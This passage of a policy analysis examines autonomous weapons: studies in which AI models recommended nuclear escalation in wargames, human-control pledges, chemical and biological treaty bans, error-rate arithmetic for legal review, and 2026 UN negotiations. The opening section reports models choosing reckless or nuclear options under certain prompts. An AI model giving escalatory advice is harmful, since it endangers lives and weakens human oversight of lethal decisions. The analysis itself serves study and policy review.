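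There is good reason to suspect that the set-up influenced the results. Payne's models played characters, and their instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Some prompts said that an opportunity might not come again. A model that behaved recklessly may have been playing its part well. The games also had winners and losers but no real deaths, and a strike on the last turn has no later consequences for the player who orders it. The figures are also rough, because there were only 21 games. Even if the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 76%.

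The questions used by Jensen and colleagues also offer only five fixed options, which leave out much of what diplomats do, such as sending private messages or making conditional offers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. All the prompts were in English, and other work has found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

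Neither study had people answer the same questions or play the same games, so neither shows whether the models are more or less aggressive than officials would be. An earlier experiment on a crisis between the United States and China compared models with national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the experiment included no nuclear options.

These studies are evidence that small changes in a question can change a model's advice. They do not predict what a model would do in a real command centre, where it would have other instructions, real intelligence and a person to read its advice. An army that wants to use a model for this purpose should test the exact version and instructions it will use, with and without deadlines, and ask every question many times. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, a tester who asks five times has a 33%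 chance of never seeing it.

### Commitments to human control of launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though the wording and strength of their statements vary. Jensen and colleagues list the seven as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan.

In 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly committed to maintaining human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for such control when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024, the first time the United States and China had done so together. Their political statement did not define human control or give either country a way to check on the other, and Biden left office two months later.

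A wider agreement has been harder to reach. In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia were among the countries that voted against it, although both support human control in their own statements and were still on the list of seven in August 2026.

The two states missing from the list are Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. Under a 2022 North Korean law, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This may mean that officers, not a machine, would launch the strike under standing orders, but the law does not specify which.

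The promise covers only the decision to strike, so a government can keep it and still let computers supply the information behind that decision. A leader who has ten minutes, a false warning and a model's recommendation to strike is formally in control, but may still accept what the computers report, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Perimeter would also comply with the promise if an officer in the bunker had to press the button.

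The commitments do not clearly cover what happens after launch either. A president could personally order the launch of a Poseidon, which would satisfy the commitments, and the vehicle could then spend four days out of contact. The commitments also do not prevent a government from setting out in writing, during peacetime, who may launch and under what conditions if its leaders die.

Conventional weapons fall outside them. In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone attack reportedly damaged a Russian radar at Armavir built to detect incoming nuclear missiles. People chose that target, but an autonomous weapon that searches for and attacks air-defence radars might hit a similar radar by mistake, and the country that lost it could interpret the strike as the start of a nuclear attack.

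## Chemical and biological weapons, and how the four kinds compare

Two treaties ban chemical and biological weapons whatever their degree of autonomy, so there is no debate about how much autonomy to allow. Officials in nuclear-armed states can still have that debate about nuclear weapons because their governments regard those weapons as lawful.

### What the treaties ban

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful purpose. As UNODA quotes it, the ban includes "means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins". A member that builds a drone to carry such agents therefore breaks the treaty even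 while the drone is empty, whether a pilot or a computer flies it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is equally strict. Its first article, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, forbids members "under any circumstances" to develop, hold or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations to use them, or to help anyone else do so. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical intended as a weapon counts as one, even if the treaty doesn't list it. Writing targeting software for a drone meant to carry chemical weapons would probably count as a military preparation, even if nobody loaded the drone.

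A legal review of such a weapon would be short. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 36 requires lawyers to ask whether "any other rule of international law" prohibits the weapon. Almost every country belongs to both conventions, so its lawyers would have to reject the weapon without needing to estimate an error rate. The ICRC considers the bans on use binding even on countries outside the treaties. The only case likely to confuse a reviewer is a drone carrying the irritants that police use against rioters. The chemical convention permits these for policing but not as a method of warfare, so an army could not use the drone's irritants in battle.

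The danger therefore comes from governments that break the treaties and from armed groups that never signed them. Syria's government used chemical weapons many times in its civil war. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can inspect its members, but the biological convention has no verification system, and an attempt to create one in the 1990s failed. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all countries to keep these weapons, and the means of delivering them, away from non-state groups.

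A violator has to work in secret, with fewer people to check the design and no independent testers. Its weapons are probably more prone to error than lawful ones, though nobody outside the programme could measure this.

### How an error differs

A conventional weapon that hits the wrong building does most of its harm within seconds and near the point of impact. Fires and unexploded munitions may kill people later, but counting wrong strikes still gives a fair idea of the damage.

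The count can miss most of the harm from a chemical weapon. Even if the weapon identifies its target correctly and strikes where its operator intended, the wind can carry the chemical to people nobody meant to attack. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, adds that some chemicals remain harmful for days or weeks.

In 1968, wind blew a toxic cloud from an American proving ground in Utah onto nearby farmland, where it killed thousands of sheep. According to War on the Rocks' *Drones of Mass Destruction*, public anger helped prompt the review that ended the American biological weapons programme. The accident involved no enemy interference or mistaken target, so even perfect target identification would not have prevented it.

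Stopping the weapon also achieves less. Operators who stop a drone that is attacking the wrong vehicles save everyone it has not yet hit. Once a chemical weapon has released its contents, only warnings, evacuation and medical treatment can help the people downwind. Soldiers may have protective equipment, but civilians rarely do. A government that denies the release can't warn the people at risk, so secrecy lengthens the time to corrective action.

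A contagious biological agent can spread long after the weapon has stopped operating. Suppose each infected person infects two others. One case becomes 63 in total after five rounds of infection and 2,047 after ten. Health authorities who respond one round later face about twice as many cases. The drone in the worked example could make at most eight wrong strikes because it carried eight missiles, but an epidemic has no such limit. The outbreak would die out if treatment and quarantine reduced the average to 0.8 new infections per person, but that depends on doctors and the public, and the weapon's operators have no control over it.

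Biological agents that do not spread from person to person are closer to chemical ones in this respect. But illness may take days to appear, so people may not learn of an attack until long after the weapon has gone.

A reviewer of conventional weapons must still consider chemical releases, because an ordinary warhead can cause one by hitting a factory or storage tank. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, but chemical plants have only the general protection given to civilian objects. A drone with software that detects propane tanks, like the Russian one in Zaporizhzhia, could easily attack a similar tank full of something toxic.

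### Whether autonomy would make these weapons more usable

*Drones of Mass Destruction*, by Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, argues that drone swarms would help attackers more than defenders. A swarm is a group of drones that communicate and adjust their behaviour to one another. Weather and terrain have always made chemical and biological weapons unreliable, and Kallenborn and Bleek think drones that can sense their surroundings could make the effects more predictable. More predictable weapons might also harm fewer bystanders, which could weaken the moral objection to them. Kallenborn and Bleek describe some of these uses as already possible and others as "futuristic, but plausible".

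In *The weaponization of artificial intelligence*, Dresp-Langley (2023) goes further and imagines autonomous chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, including drones the size of insects. She gives no example of one that works, so this is speculation.

Marc-Michael Blum's chapter on chemical weapons, in the collection by Reinhold and colleagues, gives evidence for a more sceptical view. He describes an armed group with considerable resources that made a chemical agent but could not use it with any meaningful success. The group could not control the effects even though it had an agent and a way to carry it. Blum still takes the danger seriously because he thinks AI could reduce the expertise an attacker needs, but in January 2025 he knew of no real case. In the same collection, Filippa Lentzos concludes that it is still unclear how much AI will change the biological threat.

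Coordination is another obstacle. Terrorists could easily buy many drones, but Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022), in *Swarming Terror*, expect terrorists to have considerable difficulty coordinating the drones in an attack.

The sceptics have the better case on whether autonomy would make these weapons easier to control. Autonomy mainly helps a weapon navigate and find a target, but it can't change the wind after a release or confine a disease to one army. Better sensing might make a chemical weapon somewhat more predictable, but a contagious agent would still spread through people the weapon never encountered. No public evidence shows that anyone has used an autonomous chemical or biological weapon, so both sides reason from older weapons and a few failed attacks. Greater precision would not make these weapons lawful, since the treaties have no exception for accurate ones.

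### The four kinds compared

Past wars suggest that one chemical error would usually be closer in scale to a conventional error than to a nuclear one. Kallenborn puts deaths from chemical weapons in the First World War at about 90,000, among 1.3 million casualties, but these came from many attacks over several years. The single bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 20,000 soldiers and between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians.

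| | Conventional | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a single error | Usually a few deaths, sometimes hundreds | Tens of thousands of deaths or more if it hits a city | From none to thousands of deaths, depending on weather and who is nearby | From none to an epidemic, if the agent is contagious |
| Harm after the weapon stops | Little, apart from fires and unexploded munitions | Fallout, possibly for years | Possibly for days or weeks | For as long as an outbreak lasts |
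| Whether people can reverse it | They can repair buildings but not undo deaths | No, and cleaning up may take decades | Treatment and cleaning can limit it | Treatment and quarantine may contain it, but nobody can recall the agent |
| Pressure to escalate | Often low, but high after a strike on a sensitive target | Extreme, with minutes to decide | High, because the victim may assume that the attack was deliberate | High once the victim identifies an attacker, which may take weeks |
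| Chance to learn from small failures | Good, if the army records them | Poor, because the evidence is mostly false alarms and accidents without a nuclear explosion | Poor, because nobody can lawfully test or use the weapon | Poor, for the same reason |
| Legal status | Lawful within the laws of war, though treaties ban some types | No ban that the nuclear-armed states accept | The 1993 convention bans it | The 1972 convention bans it |

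A 2012 Washington Post poll cited by Kallenborn offers some evidence of the pressure to escalate. In the poll, 17% of respondents wanted the United States to take part militarily in Syria's civil war. Support rose to 63% if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against its own people, and to 70% if it lost control of them. The last figure is the most relevant to accidents, because an unintended release would look like a loss of control.

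Governments do not always act on such pressure. President Obama had warned that chemical attacks would change his thinking about intervening in Syria, but he decided not to intervene. President Trump ordered strikes on Syria in April 2018 after further attacks.

### How rare an error would have to be

The table suggests that no single error rate can suit all four kinds. Suppose an army will accept an average of 0.01 deaths by error per mission, or one death in every 100 missions. This bar is an assumption, and a real army might choose a very different one. The highest error rate it allows is:

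Tolerable chance of error per mission = 0.01 / deaths per error

By the 3/n rule, the number of error-free trials needed is about three divided by that chance. Each trial is a complete mission under realistic conditions, not a single encounter with a look-alike.

| Deaths per error | Tolerable chance per mission | Error-free trials needed | Time needed at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
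| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | About 820 years |

An army could complete the first programme and perhaps the second, but not the third. It could not even start such a programme for a chemical or biological weapon, because a realistic trial would mean releasing the agent. A simulation would not be an adequate substitute, since it would rest on assumptions about the weather and how people behave in an emergency.

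In the worked example, the weapon that searches only 5 km² has a 0.05% chance of a wrong strike. If each wrong strike kills ten people, it causes an average of 0.005 deaths per mission, half the limit. The munition that searches 4,625 km² has a 37% chance of a wrong strike when no real targets are present, so it causes an average of 3.7 deaths per mission, 370 times the limit. If the first weapon kept the same seeker and search area but carried a warhead that killed 100,000 people, it would also fail, with an average of 50 deaths per mission.

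#### Why the calculation may be too lenient

The bar limits expected deaths, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. At the highest rates it allows, an error that kills ten people and one that kills 100,000 both cause about 100 deaths on average over 10,000 missions. But the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people over those missions and otherwise kills nobody. An army that wants above all to avoid catastrophe should set a stricter bar for a weapon that could make the second error.

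For a contagious agent, there may be no typical number of deaths to put into the formula. Suppose 99 errors out of 100 kill ten people each, and the other starts an epidemic that kills a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per error, so the tolerable chance of an error is 1 in a million. A reviewer who knew only the usual outcome would allow a chance of 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times too high.

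#### Whether safeguards can replace trials

Engineers could answer that they can test the safeguards separately instead of testing the whole weapon 30 million times. If an error can happen only when two independent safeguards both fail, and each fails once in about 3,200 missions, both will fail together once in about 10 million missions. Supporting the failure rate for each safeguard takes only about 9,500 trials.

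This is a good reason to build independent safeguards into a nuclear weapon, but the calculation holds only if they are in fact independent. If a single cause defeats both safeguards once in 100,000 missions, the error is 100 times too frequent. A single cause produced the American false alarm of 1979, which reached four command centres at once. Ruling out such a shared cause by testing would take 30 million trials of the complete weapon, so adding safeguards lowers the risk but does not show that it is low enough.

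### Whether massed conventional weapons belong in the same class

The calculation so far assumes that a conventional error kills ten people, but a flaw shared by many weapons could kill far more. The 100 drones in the earlier example could make 800 wrong strikes before running out of missiles, killing 8,000 people at ten deaths per strike. If an army launched 10,000 single-use munitions and a shared flaw sent every one to a crowded place, 100,000 people would die at the same rate, as many as in the nuclear example.

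The chance of that flaw that the army can accept depends on whether its limit applies to each munition or to the whole operation. If the army allows an average of 0.01 deaths per munition, it allows an average of 100 deaths per operation, and the flaw can occur in at most one in 1,000 operations. If it allows an average of 0.01 deaths for the whole operation, the flaw can occur in at most one in 10 million. A manufacturer that reports risk per munition can therefore make a very large attack look as safe as a small one.

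#### What counts as mass destruction

In a 1977 resolution, the UN General Assembly defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons of comparable destructive effect. Kallenborn objects that chemical and biological weapons vary too much to serve as a standard. Attackers have used some of them to kill a single person, and by that measure a handgun would also be a weapon of mass destruction. The historian Seth Carus found 20 definitions of the term in use within the American government alone.

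Critics of the term, quoted in another War on the Rocks article, say that before the 2003 invasion it made Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons seem as dangerous as nuclear ones.

Kallenborn instead finds three reasons why governments have treated these weapons separately. They can kill very large numbers of people, they harm civilians indiscriminately, and they work through disease, poison or radiation instead of blast and impact. He thinks the first two reasons also apply to armed swarms that move and choose targets without human control, so he counts them as weapons of mass destruction. He accepts that the third does not apply and that swarms are less lethal than the traditional kinds. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a notice for one of his talks, likens them to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and potentially small nuclear weapons.

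Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, reaches a similar conclusion about large swarms, arguing that no operator could meaningfully control thousands of drones and that one faulty drone could spread its mistake to the others. In her example, a drone selects a school bus as a target and the rest of the swarm begins to attack school buses. If drones carry a chemical or nuclear payload, she classes the payload as the weapon of mass destruction and the drones as "only vehicles".

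The argument about scale is sound, but the evidence of actual harm is thin. Kallenborn wrote for the Modern War Institute that Intel had flown 2,018 drones at once by 2018, and that they could have caused mass casualties if they had carried bombs. But Intel flew them in a display, with no enemy to shoot them down. His closest wartime example was an attack by 10 to 13 crude drones on Russian forces in Syria in January 2018. Russia said it had stopped them all, while the rebels claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher, and nobody has confirmed either claim. The drones did not coordinate, so they were not a swarm by his definition. An older article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made the same distinction and found only "proto-swarms" in use. Kallenborn also wrote much of this literature, so fewer analysts have reached his conclusion independently than the number of articles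 suggests.

The argument about civilians is weaker, because it depends on where a military uses the weapons. Kallenborn concedes that warships on the open sea are easier to distinguish from civilian vessels than soldiers are from farmers. A large swarm that could attack only warships far from shipping lanes might kill no civilians, whereas a contagious agent can't be limited in this way.

The label would have a modest legal effect. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty restrict where countries may place weapons of mass destruction, so they would also apply to swarms. Neither would prohibit an army from launching a swarm over a city. Viveros Álvarez accepts that the label would bring no immediate restriction, but hopes that the stigma would deter governments.

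#### What difference remains

Enough conventional weapons can kill as many people as a nuclear warhead. They differ from the other three kinds mainly in that someone may be able to interrupt the attack. If the army releases its 10,000 munitions in groups and stops after the first 100, the shared flaw kills 1,000 people instead of 100,000. Nobody can stop a nuclear explosion after 1% of the deaths, or recall a contagious agent after the first few infections.

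The difference disappears if the army launches all 10,000 at once and cannot call them back. A reviewer should then assess them as a single weapon that could kill 100,000 people, even though each carries only a small explosive charge.

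## Which limits to set and when to refuse the weapon

An army can often make an autonomous weapon safer by restricting how commanders use it, without changing the seeker. A reviewer has to decide which restrictions to impose and how tight to make them, and recognise when no restriction would be enough.

### Working back from an acceptable risk

Until now the worked example has started with a search area and ended with a chance of a wrong strike. To set a limit, a reviewer starts with the chance the army will accept and works back to the area. If no real target is present:

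Largest area = −ln(1 − acceptable chance) / (look-alikes per km² × misidentification rate)

The natural logarithm, ln, undoes the e^(−L) in the original formula. When the acceptable chance is small, the numerator is almost equal to it. The table is for an army that accepts a 1% chance and a munition that searches 1,850 km² an hour, as before.

| Look-alikes | Misidentification rate | Largest area | Search time |
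|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 km² | 1% | About 100 km² | 3 minutes 16 seconds |
| One per 100 km² | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 km² | 33 minutes |
| One per 100 km² | 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 km² | 5 hours 26 minutes |
| One per km² (a town) | 1% | About 1 km² | 2 seconds |
| One per km² (a town) | 1 in 10,000 | About 100 km² | 3 minutes 16 seconds |

In its full flight of 2.5 hours, the munition covers about 46 times the ground allowed in the first row. A seeker that errs once in 10,000 encounters could be allowed to search for longer than the fuel would last, but the army would need about 30,000 trials without an error to support that rate. Over a town, even this seeker could be allowed to search for only about three minutes.

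The rate in the formula should be the upper bound from the tests rather than the manufacturer's best estimate. The density of look-alikes also needs a margin, because twice as many as expected would halve the permitted area. If the 1% covers a whole operation with 20 munitions, each may search only 5 km².

### Limits on the search and the attacks

A shorter list of permitted targets means fewer look-alikes. Suppose nine out of ten look-alikes in the example resemble army trucks and the rest resemble tanks. A munition that may attack only tanks can then search about 1,000 km² at the same 1% risk, but it can't attack any enemy trucks, including those that carry rockets. An enemy who works out the rule will put more weapons on trucks, and commanders will soon ask to put trucks back on the list.

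A target type also leaves out the target's situation, so a tank still fits the type when its crew is trying to surrender. This matters most when the targets are people. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban weapons that select people by data such as weight, heat or sound. A soldier and a farmer give off much the same heat, and a heat sensor cannot show that the soldier is wounded or has surrendered.

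Confining the weapon to a smaller area reduces the number of look-alikes it passes, and the army can study the ground more closely beforehand. But a mobile target can escape by driving out of the area, and the limit fails if the weapon's navigation is wrong. Suppose the permitted area is a square 10 km on each side, in open country beside a town, and jammed satellite signals put the weapon 1 km off course towards the town. A tenth of its search is then over the town, and the chance of a wrong strike rises from 1% to about 10%. An old map that omits a new suburb can have the same effect. The reviewer should therefore require a margin around the area at least as wide as the largest likely navigation error.

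A time limit also reduces the area searched, and it limits how outdated the commander's information can become during the search. It works even when the weapon can't determine its position, because a clock needs no satellite signal. A munition that stops searching after three minutes can travel only about 10 km in that time, in any direction. The clock should start when the weapon is first allowed to attack, because if it started at launch, the weapon might use up its three minutes on the way to the target.

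A three-minute flight limit makes the weapon much less effective militarily, since a radar crew can switch off for three minutes far more easily than for two and a half hours. A commander may respond by launching repeatedly, but twenty such flights over fresh ground have an 18% chance of at least one wrong strike. He may also ask for ten-minute flights, which can look like a small concession in the middle of a battle but raise the chance of a wrong strike per flight from 1% to 3%.

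A cap on the number of attacks lowers the damage potential but doesn't make the first error less likely. With no real targets present, the 12-hour drone in the example has an 89% chance of at least one wrong strike, even if it has to stop after each attack and wait for a person. But if that person spots the error and ends the mission, the average falls from 2.2 wrong strikes to 0.9. The cap also means the drone can destroy only one truck in a convoy before it has to wait. A cap on each weapon does little when an army launches many, because 100 drones with one attack each can still make 100 wrong strikes before anyone reviews the results. If jamming keeps operators from approving a second attack, commanders will be tempted to approve several in advance.

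Restricting the weapon to places without civilians, such as deserts or the open sea, reduces the number of things it could mistake for a target and the harm from a wrong strike. The enemy can respond by moving into towns, where the restriction protects enemy forces as well as residents. The restriction also depends on knowing where civilians are, which is difficult because refugees, herders and fishing crews move. It doesn't prevent escalation either, since a drone that sinks a neutral country's warship far from any civilian could still widen the war.

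### Limits that stop the weapon or keep it as tested

A recall order shortens the time to corrective action if it gets through. When communications are jammed, it is safer to have the weapon stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue. In the example, each further minute of search adds about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a wrong strike, so a munition that needs permission every three minutes adds at most about one point after it loses contact. But the enemy can stop such a weapon with a jammer, and may try to fake the permission.

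A self-deactivating weapon destroys or disarms itself after a set time, unlike an ordinary landmine, and needs no communications link to do so. The army loses munitions that might have found a target later, and the mechanism can fail. If it fails in 1% of munitions, an attack with 10,000 could leave up to 100 live ones on the ground.

Supervision also lets people correct errors sooner, and a supervisor may notice something the rules don't cover. It requires trained people and radio traffic that the enemy might trace. It fails when the link fails, when one person has too many weapons to watch, or when that person has come to trust them too much. With a single-use munition, it helps only if the supervisor can abort the attack before impact.

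How much supervision a weapon needs depends on its task. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against a uniform rule, because milder control may be enough for some defences against rockets and missiles, and for weapons in very limited environments. They also criticise a Dutch approach insofar as it frees a weapon from human restraint after launch, especially where there are civilians.

Recall and supervision should not count as two independent safeguards, because the same jammer can defeat both. A time limit, a cap on attacks and a frozen model all keep working without a communications link.

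A ban on learning during operation keeps test results relevant to the weapon in the air, but the weapon then adapts only as fast as engineers can retrain and retest it. The ban can fail without anyone openly breaking it if a manufacturer does not count storing data in flight as learning.

### What the American directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires limits on area and time but leaves their size to the commander. Tests must show that the weapon stays within those limits or, if it cannot, ends the engagement or requests further input from an operator.

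A jammed weapon cannot receive that input, so it must stop attacking when it reaches the edge of its permitted area or its time runs out. Until then, this rule lets it keep attacking without a link. The rule also sets no maximum, so a commander who intends a search of 4,625 km² complies as fully as one who intends 5 km², provided the weapon stays inside the intended area.

Other provisions could still lead officials to reject the larger search. The weapon must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Three officials must approve formal development of any weapon that needs a senior review, and three must later approve its fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", but a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon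 to notify Congress of any waiver.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update the White House ordered, so these rules are still from the 2023 edition.

### The Red Cross position

Anews reports that in November 2026 the ICRC urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the development and use of all others.

The two bans rest on different arguments. Engineers can partly measure how predictable a weapon is, so more testing or a smaller search area might exempt a weapon from the first ban. The second ban would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the ICRC, told KPBS that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

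Both the directive and the ICRC's proposal could allow a munition that attacks only radars, if its effects were predictable and its search restricted. The directive does not rule out people as targets, so it could also allow a drone that searches for individual soldiers. The ICRC would ban that drone whatever its error rate.

Others had proposed similar limits earlier. In *Target profiles* (2020), the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, proposed banning weapons that target people, weapons that could change the conditions under which they apply force, and weapons whose users cannot effectively understand those conditions. Users of any other system would have to control when, where and for how long it operates. A report by SIPRI (2020), a Stockholm peace research institute that worked with the ICRC, also treated human control as a possible basis for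 international limits.

### What the UN expert group agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states add protocols to ban or restrict particular weapons. Its group of governmental experts spent three years on a set of non-binding "elements" for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, and adopted them by consensus on 5 September 2026.

*Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the GGE on LAWS, asked states to limit the scale of an operation, including the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". It also asked them to keep each weapon within a "defined perimeter" and ensure that it did not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft gave no numbers, so two states could both follow it even if one allowed an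 area a thousand times larger than the other did.

The draft also called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. A weapon that nobody could recall would therefore have satisfied this provision if it had a reliable timer.

States then weakened the text in several stages. On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph that Austria said covered manufacturing, among other matters. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He also used the word "material" throughout, because he found terms such as "substantially" too ambiguous.

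The next day, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to keep two points in the text: that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and that people can deactivate it. After the adoption, Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version had dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. It blamed states including Russia and the United States for the weaker wording. It does not list the limits on duration and area among the deletions, which suggests, but does not prove, that they survived.

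The text still contained some form of the rule on mission parameters a few hours before the adoption, when Türkiye explained how it read the rule. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the paragraph does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within parameters that a person authorised beforehand. On that reading, the paragraph might not stop a weapon from learning in flight. A seeker that gradually learns to mistake buses for tanks keeps the same permitted area, time and target list, so a manufacturer could argue that its mission parameters haven't changed. A reviewer who wants to prevent this should ban changes to the targeting model itself.

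The chair also recorded that the group understood its definition to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A drone that can attack on its own would therefore count even if its operators always approve the targets. The group understood a "specific group of targets" to include a formation that the attackers have identified, but not a whole class of objects from which the system picks. This is close to the American distinction, and it leaves open the same question about a formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

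### The November conference and the states' reasons

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Support for negotiations had grown by then. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them CCW members. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that called for negotiations on "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding, which may help explain why so many more countries supported it.

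Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed a compromise of 15 days of negotiation each year and a draft by 2028. At the conference, the United States suggested five years of talks on optional guidelines, and Russia delayed the opening by objecting to the agenda, as KPBS reported. Any member can block a decision because the CCW works by consensus.

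The conference gave the experts a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. They will also recommend what legal force it should have, and a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also a "glass half full or half empty", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately.

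#### Why many states want binding rules

Supporters think technology will overtake slow negotiations. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, in The Straits Times, carried In den Bosch's warning in March that delay could make any agreement come too late. He also described the argument that there are gaps in accountability because the laws of war place duties on states and people, not on machines.

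Hinds points out that a commander remains responsible for an unlawful attack under existing law. The difficulty is therefore probably in proving that responsibility, because it might be hard to show in court that a commander should have foreseen an error that the engineers had not foreseen either. Rules that required commanders to record the area, time and target list before an attack would make this easier.

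Austria wants legal clarity because it fears that many national interpretations would weaken the law. At the September meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it said that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disagreements.

#### Why the United States, Russia and others resist

The United States and Russia say existing law is enough and prefer national guidelines. According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States also sought flexibility in the September text, including on how people exercise their judgment. In March, the American delegation opposed the phrase "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

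At the September meeting, Russia accepted that humanitarian law applies and that human control helps to ensure compliance, but said each state should choose its own form of control. It saw no convincing case for new preventive bans and argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. The Russian delegate gave no error rates to support this claim. Türkiye also opposes a binding instrument, and says that references to control should not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

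Opponents of a new treaty are right that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A government may also fear accepting limits that its enemy rejects. Several European countries recently left the landmine ban because of threats from Russia. But existing law does not set a maximum search area for a given seeker that a reviewer could apply, and a government can change its own guidelines whenever it wants more freedom.

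A treaty based on the 2025 draft would require each state to set limits, and other states could ask what they were, but it would not supply a figure either. If states fail to agree within the CCW, some may write a treaty elsewhere, as In den Bosch warned, but those most opposed to it would probably not join.

### When to refuse the weapon

The table sets out grounds for refusal and how far states agree on each. A reviewer should treat any one of them as sufficient.

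| Reason to refuse | How far states agree |
|---|---|
| It carries a chemical or biological payload | Almost completely, because two treaties already ban it |
| Nobody can anticipate and limit its effects where the army means to use it | Widely in principle, but they disagree about naming predictability as a requirement |
| It can keep attacking outside its permitted area or time | The American directive forbids this, but no binding treaty contains the same rule |
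| Its targeting model learns during operation and tests cannot cover the changes | Partly, because a rule on "mission parameters" may not cover a change in the model |
| Nobody can stop it, and its worst failure would be a catastrophe | They disagree about how much control is necessary after launch |
| It selects people as targets | They strongly disagree |
| It is safe enough only under limits that make it useless | Each army decides for itself |

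A nuclear weapon with any real freedom to search fails the fifth test. States' promises of human control over nuclear launch do not clearly rule out such a weapon, so the reviewer may have to refuse it because of the risk alone.

The same test should be applied carefully to defensive weapons. An operator may not have time to stop an interceptor once it has been fired at an incoming missile, but the interceptor encounters few objects it could mistake for a missile and has little time to do damage. A reviewer could reasonably approve it, with tight limits on where it may fire, and still refuse a drone that searches a town without a communications link to an operator.

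The dispute about targeting people is partly moral and partly practical. Suppose a weapon looks for enemy soldiers in a town with 1,000 civilians outdoors per km² and mistakes 1 in 10,000 of them for a soldier. To keep the chance of a wrong strike at 1%, it can search only 0.1 km², a square with sides of just over 300 metres. If it misidentifies 1% of civilians, the sides shrink to about 32 metres. A reviewer could refuse such a weapon for use in towns on these practical grounds, without accepting the ICRC's moral argument.

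In a fenced military zone that civilians cannot enter, the same calculation might allow the weapon. The weapon would still have to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, and a reviewer should refuse it if tests could not show that it did. If it passed those tests, the remaining objection would be the moral one, on which governments disagree.
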